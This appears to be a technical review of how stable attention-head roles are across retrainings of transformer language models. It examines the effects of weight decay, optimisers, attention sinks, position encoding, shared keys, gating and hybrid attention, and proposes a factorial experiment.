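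Bayram's data suggest that sharing may indeed make heads more alike. In a separate run, Llama-3.1-8B had 51 retrieval heads in 35 of its 256 groups, whereas random placement would spread them over about 47. Bayram concludes that the heads don't cluster within groups, since only one of the 35 groups consisted entirely of retrieval heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, 58 retrieval heads occupied 27 of 112 groups, where random placement would again give about 47. Retrieval heads may simply be concentrated in certain layers, which would also put more of them in the same groups. Shuffling the labels within each layer would show how much of the clustering this explains.

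Ablation results are also hard to compare between models where each head has its own keys and values and models whose heads share them. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that switching off the most influential head changed 43 to 63 percent of answers in the first group, but 20 percent in the second. The models differ in other ways, so sharing may not be the cause. Still, a head in Llama 3.1 could do the same job as one in Llama 2 and appear less important when switched off. Comparing the effect of switching off each head with that of switching off random heads in the same model would be safer than comparing raw losses across models.

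The hardest obstacle is the lack of refits. Suppose the average best match between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 were 0.65. If two refits of Llama 2 matched each other at 0.67, the new release would have changed little beyond what a new seed changes. If they matched at 0.90, it would have changed a great deal. With a prime for a refit and S for the average best match, the effect of the release is

R = ½[S(2, 2′) + S(3.1, 3.1′)] − S(2, 3.1)

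Only the last term is measurable with the published models. Chat and long-context versions of Llama 2 can't replace the refits because they inherit its heads, and the refits that Bali and colleagues trained are too small, with at most 124 million parameters. Even with proper refits, R would give the combined effect of every change that Meta made between the two models.

Researchers could do a smaller study without refits by running Bayram's test on both models and recording each retrieval head's attention to the passphrase in each of the 100 or so texts. Two heads would count as a match if they succeed and fail on the same texts, even if the models tokenise those texts differently. Longer texts and some passphrase positions are harder for every head, so the comparison should be among texts of the same length with the passphrase in the same position. Shuffling the texts within those groups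 would give a chance level for the best match. This would show whether each of Llama 2's 42 retrieval heads has a plausible counterpart among Llama 3.1's 47, though only for this role.

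## Effects of the optimiser and weight decay

Comparisons between releases can't isolate a cause, but Bali and colleagues come close by training the same designs with and without weight decay. They found that heads matched better between refits when training included weight decay, and they suspect it helps by limiting the growth of the weights. The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, which is fairly good.

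### Adam and AdamW

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients, which measure how the loss responds to each weight, into changes in the weights. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced a rule that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

Both averages start at zero, so Adam first corrects them for that, which gives m̂ and v̂. It then updates the weight θ:

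θ_t = θ_{t−1} − α m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Here α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ makes the step size almost independent of the gradient's size, so each step is close to α if the gradient keeps the same sign. A weight with a weak but consistent gradient can therefore keep growing throughout training.

AdamW subtracts one more term, the weight decay:

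θ_t = θ_{t−1} − α m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε) − αλθ_{t−1}

The constant λ sets the strength of the decay, and with λ = 0 the rule is Adam. The older L2 regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that this differs from weight decay when used with Adam, because Adam also divides the penalty's gradient by √v̂. Weights with large gradients then shrink relatively little, whereas AdamW shrinks every weight at the same rate.

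Weight decay grows in proportion to the weight, so a weight stops growing once decay cancels the updates that increase it. With AdamW, Bali and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a λ of 0.1, so decay removes 0.001 percent of a weight at each step. Their smaller models trained on 2 billion tokens in batches of five sequences, which comes to about 390,000 steps if each sequence had the full 1,024 tokens. Over that many steps, decay alone would shrink a weight to 2 percent of its starting value.

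As a rough illustration of how weight decay limits growth, suppose a weight starts at zero and its gradient is pure noise. Without decay, its typical size keeps growing and reaches about 0.06 by the end of training, whereas with decay it levels off at about 0.02.

In a large model, weight decay can take a long time to offset the growth of the weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, also with a λ of 0.1. Its query and key weights grew until somewhere between 120 and 180 billion tokens, when decay began to dominate. The value weights kept growing until the end of training, though more and more slowly.

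### How larger weights sharpen attention

Doubling both W_Q and W_K multiplies every attention score by four. Suppose a head in refit A gives three tokens scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and its best match in refit B gives them 0.5, 1 and 0. The table shows the attention weights before and after doubling the matrices in both refits.

| Query and key matrices | Attention in refit A | Attention in refit B | Cosine |
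|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Doubled | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.87, 0.02 | 0.27 |

The refits disagree about the same two tokens in both rows, but the larger weights turn a slight difference between the refits' patterns into a large one.

Larger weights don't always have this effect. If refit B's scores are 1, 0 and 0.5, both refits give the same token the highest score, and doubling the matrices raises the cosine from 0.96 to 0.99. Sharper attention tends to lower the cosine when refits differ on the top token and raise it when they differ only on the others. Whether it lowers stability overall depends on which kind of difference is more common, and no one seems to have measured that.

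*Learning Less Is More* (2026) includes a proof of how far apart the scores must be for sharp attention. To put at least 1 − ε of its weight on one of N tokens, a head needs a gap between its highest and lowest scores of at least

log((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε)

To put 90 percent of its attention weight on one token, a head needs a score gap of at least 6.1 with 50 tokens and 9.1 with 1,000. A head therefore needs larger query-key products to attend as sharply in a longer text.

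Growth in keys and queries may also be self-reinforcing. According to *QUEST* (2026), when information from one token helps another token reduce the loss, the first token's key and the second token's query both grow. Larger keys can then make the related queries grow further.

### Training with and without weight decay

The 26 configurations that Bali and colleagues trained form 13 pairs, each comparing Adam without decay to AdamW with a λ of 0.1.

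| Design | Pairs | Refits in each set | Learning rate without and with decay | Gain in stability with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 2 to 8 layers | 6 | 50 | 0.0001 in both | Clear |
| With MLP blocks, 2 or 4 layers | 4 | 50 | 0.0001 in both | Small |
| With MLP blocks, 8 layers | 2 | 50 | 0.0001 in both | Clear |
| GPT-2 small, 12 layers | 1 | 5 | 0.00005 and 0.0001 | Clear |

Perplexity on a separate set of Wikipedia text was nearly the same with and without weight decay, so the gain in stability came with little or no loss in performance. Decay also narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers. Some narrowing was almost inevitable, since first-layer heads in the eight-layer model already scored 1.0 without decay and could not improve. In the deeper models, the least stable layer was still around the middle.

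The GPT-2 small result is the hardest to interpret, because the listed settings differ in learning rate as well as decay. The run without decay had half the learning rate, which should have slowed the growth of its weights. If large weights cause instability, this would make the benefit of decay look smaller than it is. But a lower rate could also leave the heads less fully trained, which might make them less stable for reasons unrelated to weight size. With only five refits in each set, this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of decay.

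The other 12 pairs don't have this problem, because they had the same learning rate, batch size and training text. Eight of them showed a clear gain, which is good evidence that weight decay raises the stability score in small models.

The size of the gain is less certain because an unusual anchor refit could distort it. Using each refit as the anchor in turn would show how much this matters and require no new training.

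Bali and colleagues suggest that the gain was small in shallow models with MLP blocks because their weights had grown little. But attention-only models with two and four layers improved clearly, so shallowness can't be the only reason. Perhaps the heads' weights grow more when there are no MLP blocks to do part of the computation. The shallow models with MLP blocks may also have been so stable already that they had little room to improve.

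### Whether smaller weights explain the gain

In 25 of the 26 configurations, a layer's stability was negatively correlated with the average size of its heads' query matrices. This correlation prompted the idea that large weights cause instability.

| Layers | Configurations | Range of correlations | Needed for significance at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −1 in seven, +1 in one | Not possible |
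| 4 | 8 | −0.22 to −0.96 | ±0.95 |
| 8 | 8 | −0.03 to −0.84 | ±0.71 |
| 12 | 2 | −0.51 and −0.82 | ±0.58 |

The correlations for two-layer models tell us very little, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1 unless the layers tie. Among the ten deeper configurations, which have 8 or 12 layers, only three correlations are individually significant.

All ten correlations are negative, but these configurations share a dip in stability in the middle layers, so anything that tends to peak there would correlate negatively with stability in all of them. A better test would compare the same layer across refits to see whether the refits with larger query weights match the others less well.

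The size of the query matrices is also an imperfect measure of sharpness, because doubling W_Q and halving W_K leaves every attention score unchanged. The size of the product W_QW_Kᵀ would be a better measure.

Bali and colleagues also checked whether AdamW had limited growth, and found that heads' outputs were consistently smaller with it. A head's output depends on its value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, as well as its attention pattern, so the check shows that weight decay shrinks outputs, but not that the query and key weights shrank or that smaller weights made the heads more stable.

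Decay could raise the stability score in several other ways, all of which are untested hypotheses:

- **Softer patterns.** If decay makes attention more diffuse, the cosine between unrelated heads rises too. The refits could then score higher without having learned more similar roles.
- **Forgetting the starting weights.** Adam's final weights are the random starting weights plus every update. With AdamW, only about 2 percent of the starting weights would remain at the end of the smaller runs. Refits may be more alike because less of what made them different survives.
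- **Simpler heads.** Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, cite earlier work in which weight decay led to low-rank attention layers. A low-rank head uses fewer directions of the residual stream, which may leave fewer ways for refits to differ.
- **Steadier training.** *Weight Decay may matter more than µP for Learning Rate Transfer* reports that, for most of training, weight decay keeps the rate at which internal representations change consistent across models of different widths. Steadier changes might also lead refits to more similar heads.

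The first explanation, softer attention, is the easiest to test because Bali and colleagues have released the weights of all their refits. One could multiply the attention scores of the models trained without weight decay by a constant below 1, until their attention patterns were as diffuse as those of the models trained with it. If this closed most of the gap in stability, softer attention would be enough to explain the gain. Comparing each set's stability with its own chance level would then show whether the heads' roles had become more alike.

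Separating the other explanations would require new training runs. One option is to apply decay to everything except the query and key matrices. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) describes a stricter method, which fixes all the singular values of these matrices at 1, so the matrices can rotate but not grow or shrink. Decay still acts on the embeddings, the MLP blocks and the final output layer. The paper uses this method to study how small transformers learn to generalise, but the same method could test head stability. If the gain from decay disappeared when the query and key weights could not change size, that would be much stronger evidence for the growth explanation.

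### Weight decay in modular arithmetic

Bali and colleagues tried only two strengths of weight decay, so their results don't show how stability changes between those values or above 0.1. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) covers a much wider range, but in models trained only on addition modulo 97. The standard model has four layers of eight heads each and 0.82 million parameters. It trains on half of the 9,409 possible sums and must generalise to the rest.

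Such models often memorise the training examples first and learn the general rule much later, which researchers call grokking. With weight decay (λ) below about 0.016, few of Verma's standard models learned the rule in the time available. With λ between 0.1 and 2, roughly 90 to 100 percent learned it, and stronger decay reduced the training needed from 1,090 passes through the data to 83. With λ at 10, all the heads in a layer ended up with identical attention patterns.

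Verma tracked the average cosine similarity between heads in the same layer. With a λ of 1, it rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time the model learned the rule, then fell to about 0.88 as the heads became more specialised. These figures are high partly because the inputs have only three tokens, which raises the cosine even between unrelated heads.

Similarity between heads within one model can differ greatly from similarity between refits. Two refits could each have the same eight specialised heads. Every head would then have a perfect match in the other refit, giving a stability score of 1, but little in common with the other heads in its own model. If strong weight decay made every head in both refits spread its attention evenly, the score would also be 1, but only because the heads had lost their individual roles.

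Verma's results therefore show that a high stability score can hide a collapse, not that decay makes refits more alike. Perplexity was nearly unchanged in the models that Bali and colleagues trained, so a complete collapse is very unlikely there, but decay could still have made heads in the same layer somewhat more alike. The researchers already have a measure of this similarity, and comparing it between the two optimisers would help to show whether it did.

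Verma also tested whether the size of the weights affects how much heads specialise. At the point where the heads differed most in how widely they spread their attention, one set of runs restarted two of the eight heads from random weights, and another reduced the overall size of the weights to the run's median. Restarting the heads lowered the peak difference between heads by 0.038 on average. Shrinking the weights lowered it by 0.017, which was not statistically significant.

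Verma concludes that the structure of the heads' patterns matters here and the size of the weights does not. That would count against the growth explanation, but the evidence is weak. Across all runs, the direct comparison between the two interventions was not significant either, although it was in the runs with λ = 0.05. Cutting the weights once is also much milder than shrinking them at every step.

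Models trained from different seeds still behaved differently under strong weight decay. In longer runs with a λ of 1, three of five models kept the general rule to the end of training and two lost it.

### Newer limits on attention scores

Weight decay probably explains little of the difference between recent releases, because most of them seem to have used it. Han and colleagues describe a λ of 0.1 as a kind of default in pretraining runs with published settings. If two releases used this value, the contrast that Bali and colleagues studied doesn't apply to them.

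Two models with the same λ can still undergo different amounts of decay over a whole run, because the share of a weight that decay removes at each step is the learning rate times λ. Developers may also start to use larger values of λ. Han and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that a λ of 1 gave the best results after fine-tuning when they used 20 training tokens per parameter. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.3 was the best value they tried. They didn't compare heads between refits, so any effect of these larger values on head stability is unknown.

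AdamW also doesn't always keep attention scores under control. *MERIT* (2025) reports that when GPT models train with very large batches and correspondingly high learning rates, the largest scores rise sharply until heads put all their weight on one token. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) describes several more direct ways to limit the scores, which researchers also call logits:

- *Query-key normalisation* rescales each query and key to a standard size before multiplying them.
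- *Soft-capping* limits the scores themselves.
- *QK-clip* shrinks the query and key weights whenever the scores pass a threshold.

No published study seems to have measured how any of these, or the newer optimiser Muon, affects head stability. Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, making its updates about equally strong in many directions. We can only guess at its effect on stability. It might make refits more alike, because no single direction could become much stronger than the others by chance early in training, or less alike, by strengthening minor directions that differ from seed to seed.

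Query-key normalisation changes what weight decay can do. In its simplest form, every query and key has length √d, so the score after the usual division by √d is

score = √d cos(q, k)

where cos(q, k) is the cosine of the angle between them. Multiplying W_Q by any positive number now has no effect on the scores. For heads with a d of 128, as in the model that Donaghy and colleagues trained, scores must lie between −11.3 and 11.3. This is a loose limit. It allows a gap of 22.6 between the highest and lowest scores, while a head needs a gap of only 9.1 to put 90 percent of its weight on one of 1,000 tokens.

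Many models loosen the limit further by multiplying the normalised queries and keys by learned numbers called gains. Donaghy and colleagues note that OLMo 2 and Qwen3 do this. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest score in a 400-million-parameter model with gains grew for a while and then levelled off, and it stayed lower than with QK-clip.

Gains don't always level off. In an early version of *OPEN-1B*, a fault in the low-precision code removed the gradients for the queries, and the gains grew steadily to compensate. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the fault and also removed the gains. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a transformer that makes predictions from tables, reports that gains and other learned scales kept growing despite normalisation. The model's developers therefore applied weight decay to the scale itself.

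In releases such as OLMo 2 and Qwen3, weight decay can't soften attention simply by shrinking the query and key matrices. It could do so by shrinking the normalisation gains, but some recipes exempt normalisation weights from decay, as Donaghy and colleagues did.

If the growth explanation is right, weight decay should improve head stability much less in models that use query-key normalisation without gain parameters. Testing this would take four sets of refits, with and without decay and with and without normalisation. If decay helped just as much in the normalised models, the size of the query and key weights could not be the main reason it helps.

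## Effects of training data and architecture

Bali and colleagues varied weight decay, depth, the number of heads per layer and the presence of MLP blocks, then compared heads between refits. Nobody seems to have done the same for training data or newer architectural features. Studies of these factors mostly measure something narrower, such as how many heads become attention sinks or how early retrieval heads form.

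| Factor | Number or timing of heads with a role | Match between refits |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Varied with other factors | Not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Varied with other factors | Not tested |
| Rotary base (position encoding) | Varied with other factors | Not tested |
| Depth | Varied with model size | Changed alone |
| Heads per layer | Changed alone | Changed alone |
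| Keys and values shared between heads | Varied with other factors | Not tested |
| Sliding-window or linear attention | Changed alone | Not tested |
| Gated attention | Changed alone | Not tested |

### How attention sinks spread in three models

The main evidence on the effects of corpus and mixture-of-experts layers comes from Xu, who counted sinks at checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The table gives the share of all heads that passed the test.

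| Training tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 10.9% | – | – |
| 20 to 23 billion | 29.7% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 80 to 117 billion | 46.1% | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264 to 419 billion | 57.8% (end) | 70.3% | 50.8% |
| 1.4 to 1.7 trillion | – | 80.9% | 71.5% |
| 3.0 to 3.4 trillion | – | 80.9% (end) | 74.2% |
| 5.1 trillion | – | – | 75.8% (end) |

Sinks spread gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. In OLMo they jumped from 7 to 70 percent of heads between two of the sampled checkpoints.

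That jump may be less sudden than it looks. The two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, and AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) announces a checkpoint for every 1,000 training steps, so about 70 more should lie between them. The cutoff could also exaggerate the jump. On a 256-token sequence, a head can pass the cutoff with only about 11 percent of its weight on the first token. If most heads drifted from 8 to 15 percent, the count would jump even though no head had changed much. Plotting the average weight on the first token at the intermediate checkpoints would show how large and how sudden the change was.

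None of the three models ever had a sink in layers 0 or 1, and Pythia had none in layers 2 or 3 either. Xu calls the absence from the first two layers an architectural property. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) offer a possible mechanism in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In the Llama and Qwen models they examined, an early MLP block makes a few entries of the first token's vector enormous. After normalisation, that vector is nearly the same on every prompt, which gives later heads a fixed target to attend to. The MLP block that enlarges these entries is in the second layer of Llama 2 7B, so the third layer is the first that could use the target. In Qwen3 8B, the block is in the seventh layer.

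If the same mechanism operates in Xu's models, the depth at which sinks begin depends on where each model learns to build the target. That would explain why Pythia's sink-free stretch is longer. But this mechanism can't be the only way sinks form, because a model that Sun and colleagues trained with a different kind of normalisation had many sinks but no such extreme values.

### Whether the comparison separates data from architecture

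Xu presents the three models as a controlled comparison. Pythia and OLMo are both dense (they have no mixture-of-experts layers), so comparing them should show the effect of the corpus. OLMo and OLMoE were supposedly trained on the same corpus, DCLM, so comparing them should show the effect of the experts.

The second comparison is based on the mistaken premise that OLMo and OLMoE trained on the same corpus. According to AI2, this version of OLMo 1B trained on a different one, Dolma 1.7. Either the corpus or the architecture could therefore explain why the two models' curves have different shapes. The paper also reports that the final share of sinks drops by about 10 percentage points, but its figures, 80.9 and 75.8 percent, differ by 5.1 points. With one training run per model, a difference of that size could come from the random seed.

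Pythia and OLMo trained on different corpora, but OLMo also has twice as many heads, a different MLP design and ten times as many training tokens. The two models are also at different stages of training at similar token counts. Pythia had finished at 300 billion tokens, while OLMo was less than a tenth of the way through at 264 billion. Xu concedes in one passage that the timing of sinks varies with both corpus and architecture. The evidence supports this better than it supports the paper's stronger claims.

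Several of these other differences affect sinks on their own. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of DCLM, then repeated the training, changing one setting at a time. They measured the sink ratio, the share of heads whose attention to the first token passes a cutoff.

| Change | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
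| Learning rate cut to a quarter | 18.6% | 11.8 |
| Learning rate held constant after warm-up | 56.8% | 10.7 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 63.3% | 9.5 |
| Older MLP design (GELU instead of SwiGLU) | 69.3% | 10.1 |
| Loss counted only from position 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |

Each setting has only one reported result, so small differences may be noise, but most of the differences are large. Holding the learning rate constant raised the ratio by about 11 points, nearly as much as the gap between Pythia at 300 billion tokens and OLMo at 264 billion. The two studies define sinks differently, so this result doesn't explain the gap, but it shows that something other than the corpus could easily explain it.

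Earlier experiments also suggest that the learning rate affects attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) kept the product of learning rate and training steps constant, so models with lower learning rates trained for more steps. The sink measure still fell from 23 percent at the highest learning rate to 6 percent at the lowest. Batch size had no effect.

The last row of the table is the closest thing to a controlled test of training data. The model received the same text but was trained only on predictions with at least 2,048 tokens of context, and nearly all its sinks disappeared. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, by letting a head ignore distant tokens. Ordinary training always includes short contexts, though, and changing the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens barely affected the ratio. Nobody seems to have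 tested the effect of changing only the corpus.

The weight-decay result suggests that decay might also raise head stability by producing more sinks, which are easy to match between refits. This explanation requires decay to produce more sinks in small models too. Repeating the comparison of Adam and AdamW without the first token would test this explanation.

### The rotary base

Most recent open models encode position by rotation. They split each query and key into pairs of numbers and turn each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For vectors of length d, pair i turns by

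θ^(−2i/d) radians per token

where θ is the rotary base. When the model multiplies a query by a key, the two rotations partly cancel, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. Early pairs turn quickly and distinguish nearby positions. Later pairs turn slowly and can distinguish distant ones. With a d of 128, the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn if the base is 10,000, and about 2.6 million if it is 500,000. Developers raise the base to help models handle longer texts.

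Bayram tested the idea that a larger base prevents retrieval heads from forming. If it did, models with larger bases should have fewer of them. But the counts given earlier rise with the base, from 42 in Llama 2 7B (with a base of 10,000) to 47 in Llama-3.1-8B (500,000) and 59 in Qwen2.5-7B (a million).

OLMo-2-7B has the same RoPE base as Llama-3.1-8B, but it has 87 retrieval heads, a difference of 40. The two Llama models differ by only 5 heads, even though their bases differ by a factor of 50. Other factors therefore seem to affect the number of retrieval heads more than the base does.

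The larger base may still have removed some retrieval heads while other differences between the two Llamas added some. Bayram acknowledges this and claims only that the prediction failed in these four models. Isolating the effect of the base would require training models that differ only in θ.

Position encoding matters to retrieval heads once they exist. As described earlier, recall drops when they lose the slowly changing part of the position signal, but Bayram found that zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions had almost no effect. A new base changes how fast the slow dimensions rotate, so it could change how a head finds its target without changing the number of heads that pass the test.

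### Depth and the number of heads

The evidence is strongest for the effects of depth and heads per layer, because Bali and colleagues varied both between sets of refits. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models and slightly wider in models with fewer heads per layer, though part of each difference may come from how stability was measured.

Changing the number of heads usually changes their size too, because most designs divide a fixed width among them. Sun and colleagues varied the two separately. With 32 heads per layer, increasing the size of each head from 8 to 128 raised the sink ratio from 4 to 46 percent. With the size fixed at 128, increasing the number of heads from 8 to 32 raised it only from 37 to 46 percent. The researchers suggest that a small head has too few dimensions to keep the first token's key distinct from the others. A study that varies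 head count without controlling for head size could therefore attribute an effect of size to count.

### Keys and values shared between heads

In grouped-query attention, where the heads in a group share keys and values, head h in group g computes

O_h = softmax(Q_h K_gᵀ/√d) V_g

Sharing keys within groups of heads may make attention patterns more alike, which would raise the chance level of a best match. It also limits how a model can divide work among its heads, because heads that need different keys must be in different groups. With fewer possible arrangements, refits might end up with the same one more often. No study seems to have trained refits with and without sharing, so these are only hypotheses.

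In *ProxyAttn*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) found that heads in the same layer attend to much the same tokens. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a text of about 8,000 tokens and listed the 1,024 tokens that each head attended to most. In all but the first layer, the tokens on one head's list usually received most of another head's attention. The heads differed mainly in how concentrated their attention was.

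The researchers used this similarity to speed up the model. They averaged the queries and keys of several heads into one "proxy" head and used it to choose which parts of a long text those heads could skip. One proxy was enough for all 32 heads in a Llama layer. Llama skipped 69 percent of the attention computation and scored 90.2 on a long-context benchmark, compared with 89.5 with full attention. Qwen2.5-7B needed four proxies per layer and scored 87.3, compared with 87.9 with full attention.

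Qwen2.5-7B has four groups of heads with shared keys per layer, so each proxy represented one group. A Llama layer has eight such groups, and a single proxy represented them all. Shared keys can't explain the similarity between Llama's groups, because heads in different groups don't share keys.

But this similarity is loose. A list of 1,024 tokens covers an eighth of the text and will almost always include the first token. If a head puts 80 percent of its attention on the first token, any list that includes that token captures at least 80 percent of the head's attention. The results show that heads can attend to roughly the same parts of the text, not that they attend to the same individual tokens.

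*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each head in a layer contributed to the right answer on a long-context retrieval task. A few heads contributed a lot and many contributed almost nothing. These differences are compatible with *ProxyAttn*, because two heads can attend to the same passage while only one writes the answer into the residual stream.

To exploit these differences, Tan and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B into a hybrid. They kept full attention for the heads that mattered most for retrieval and gave the rest linear attention, which needs less compute, then trained the model on 15 billion more tokens. With seven linear heads for every full-attention head, it performed about as well on long texts as a hybrid that converted whole layers and had only three linear layers for every full-attention layer. This is good causal evidence that the choice of heads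 matters in that model. Because the hybrid inherited its heads from Qwen3, the experiment doesn't show where those heads would form if the model were trained again from scratch.

Mixing full-attention and linear-attention heads in the same layer would change what head numbers mean. In an ordinary transformer, swapping two heads in a layer with all their weights has no effect, but a full-attention head can't swap places with a linear one. If developers trained a mixed design from scratch several times, with full attention in the same slots, the retrieval heads would probably appear in those slots every time, and their numbers would match because of the architecture.

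### Sliding windows and linear attention

Hybrid models mix full attention with cheaper kinds. In sliding-window attention, each token can attend only to the most recent tokens, perhaps the last 128. Linear attention replaces the list of earlier tokens with a running summary of fixed size. In one simple version, the summary S and the output at token t are

S_t = γS_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ and O_t = S_t q_t

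where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes old information fade. Such a head has no softmax and so no attention pattern in the usual sense. Expanding the formula gives token s an implied weight of γ^(t−s)(k_s · q_t), but these weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. A stability score designed for softmax heads would therefore need adapting.

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence on how these mechanisms affect head roles. It compares a full-attention model with six hybrids that use a more efficient mechanism in every second layer. Three hybrids use sliding windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and the other three use different kinds of running summary. At each size, the models were trained with the same data, learning-rate schedule and batch size, and had similar numbers of parameters.

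In all six hybrids, the full-attention layers did nearly all the long-range retrieval. Limiting those layers to about 2,048 tokens greatly worsened predictions that depended on distant text. Limiting the other layers in the same way made little difference, even in models whose running summaries could in principle carry information from any distance. Changing an ordinary transformer into a hybrid therefore restricts where retrieval heads can form.

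Window size also affected when retrieval heads formed. Qiao and colleagues took the top two retrieval heads in each trained 217-million-parameter model and traced them back through earlier checkpoints. In the model with a 2,048-token window, these heads focused on the planted fact later than in the other models, and their query and key weights took longer to approach their final values. The researchers attribute this to the large window already supplying most of the useful context, so the full-attention layers gain less from learning to attend further back. With enough training, the models reached similar long-context performance.

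This is a real effect of architecture on when heads take on a role, but the evidence comes from only two heads per model. Tracing final heads backwards misses any that lost the role during training. No model was retrained with a different seed, so it is unclear whether the delay varies with the seed.

Two further experiments each changed one feature of the model with a 128-token window. Removing the position encoding from its full-attention layers raised its retrieval score from 50 to 68 in the 217-million-parameter model and from 66 to 82 in a model three times the size, with almost no effect on short texts. Mixing full and windowed heads within each layer, instead of alternating full and windowed layers, slowed learning but led to similar final performance. Tan and colleagues had success with mixed layers in *HydraHead*, but they chose the full-attention heads after seeing what each head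 did in a trained model.

Other released models would allow similar tests. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes public families of 24-layer models that keep the type of linear attention fixed and vary only the number of full-attention layers. Testing them for retrieval heads would show whether models with fewer full-attention layers have fewer retrieval heads or the same number concentrated in those layers.

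### Gates and learned sinks

Some newer designs give a head another way to do nothing, so that it no longer needs to park its attention on the first token. *Gated attention* multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token's vector x:

output = σ(w · x) × (attention-weighted average of the values)

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that a gate lets a head suppress its own output without sending attention to an unneeded token. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes such a gate for each head.

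A *learned sink* instead adds a constant to the denominator of the softmax:

weight on token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(s_i))

Here s_j is the attention score for token j and b is a number learned for each head. The weights on real tokens sum to less than 1, and the remainder adds nothing to the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) attributes this design to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The two methods are closely related because a learned sink gives exactly the ordinary softmax weights multiplied by a gate, σ(log Σ exp(s_i) − b). *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) includes a proof of this.

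Gating can greatly reduce attention sinks. In the 7-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained, a separate gate for each head cut the sink ratio from 46.0 to 6.4 percent, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. The ratio was 31.2 percent with a single gate shared by all the heads in a layer, and above 30 percent with gates that ignored the current context. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment by Qiu and colleagues, gating cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent.

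Models with equal perplexity may still have heads that function differently. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models and found that, under comparable settings, those with more sinks did better on benchmarks. Its method, which encourages sinks, beat gating on most tasks. Sinks may therefore be useful in some training setups, even if a model can learn to work without them.

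Removing attention sinks can lower a pattern-based stability score even if every head's output stays the same. For example, two heads from different refits might each put 80 percent of their weight on the first token and the remaining 20 percent on a token the other head ignores, which gives a cosine of 0.94. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to either head's output. Removing the weight on that token and leaving the rest unchanged would then lower the cosine to 0 while barely changing the outputs.

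If both models use gates instead, each head puts all its weight on its second token, and the gate multiplies the result by 0.2. Both heads write the same output as before, but the cosine between their attention patterns is now 0. Their second tokens were always different, but the weight both heads put on the sink had raised the cosine. Someone comparing refits of an older recipe with refits of a gated one could wrongly conclude that gating had made heads far less stable.

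With a learned sink, the cosine in this example is 0.94 if the researcher records the missing weight as an extra column and 0 if not. Researchers would need to state which method they used when they publish scores.

Ignoring the gate can also make heads look less stable than they are. Suppose two heads each put all their weight on one token in each row. They attend to the same token in one row, where both gates are at 0.9, and to different tokens in another, where both are at 0.1. The plain cosine between their attention patterns is 0.50. Multiplying each row by its gate first raises it to 0.99, which better reflects that the heads agree whenever they have much effect. A fair comparison between older and newer designs would leave out the first token and weight each row by how much the head writes.

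### A factorial experiment

Separating these causes would take several refits of each recipe, with recipes that differ in one factor at a time. A small version could use four factors with two settings each:

- one of two corpora, with the same tokeniser and number of tokens
- ordinary or mixture-of-experts MLP blocks
- separate or shared keys and values
- gates on or off

This gives 2⁴ = 16 recipes, and each has four neighbours that differ from it in only one factor.

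The number of refits needed depends on how much the stability score varies by chance. Suppose the average score for a pair of refits has a standard deviation of 0.03, and the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.04. Each setting then needs about 10 independent pairs, or 20 refits, for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Comparing a baseline with four recipes that each change one factor would take 5 × 20 = 100 training runs.

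The full set of 16 recipes needs fewer runs, because every run provides evidence about every factor. Four refits per recipe would make 64 runs. Each setting of each factor appears in eight recipes, which gives 16 independent pairs of runs per setting. The design would also give some evidence on whether factors interact, for example whether shared keys matter less in models with gates.

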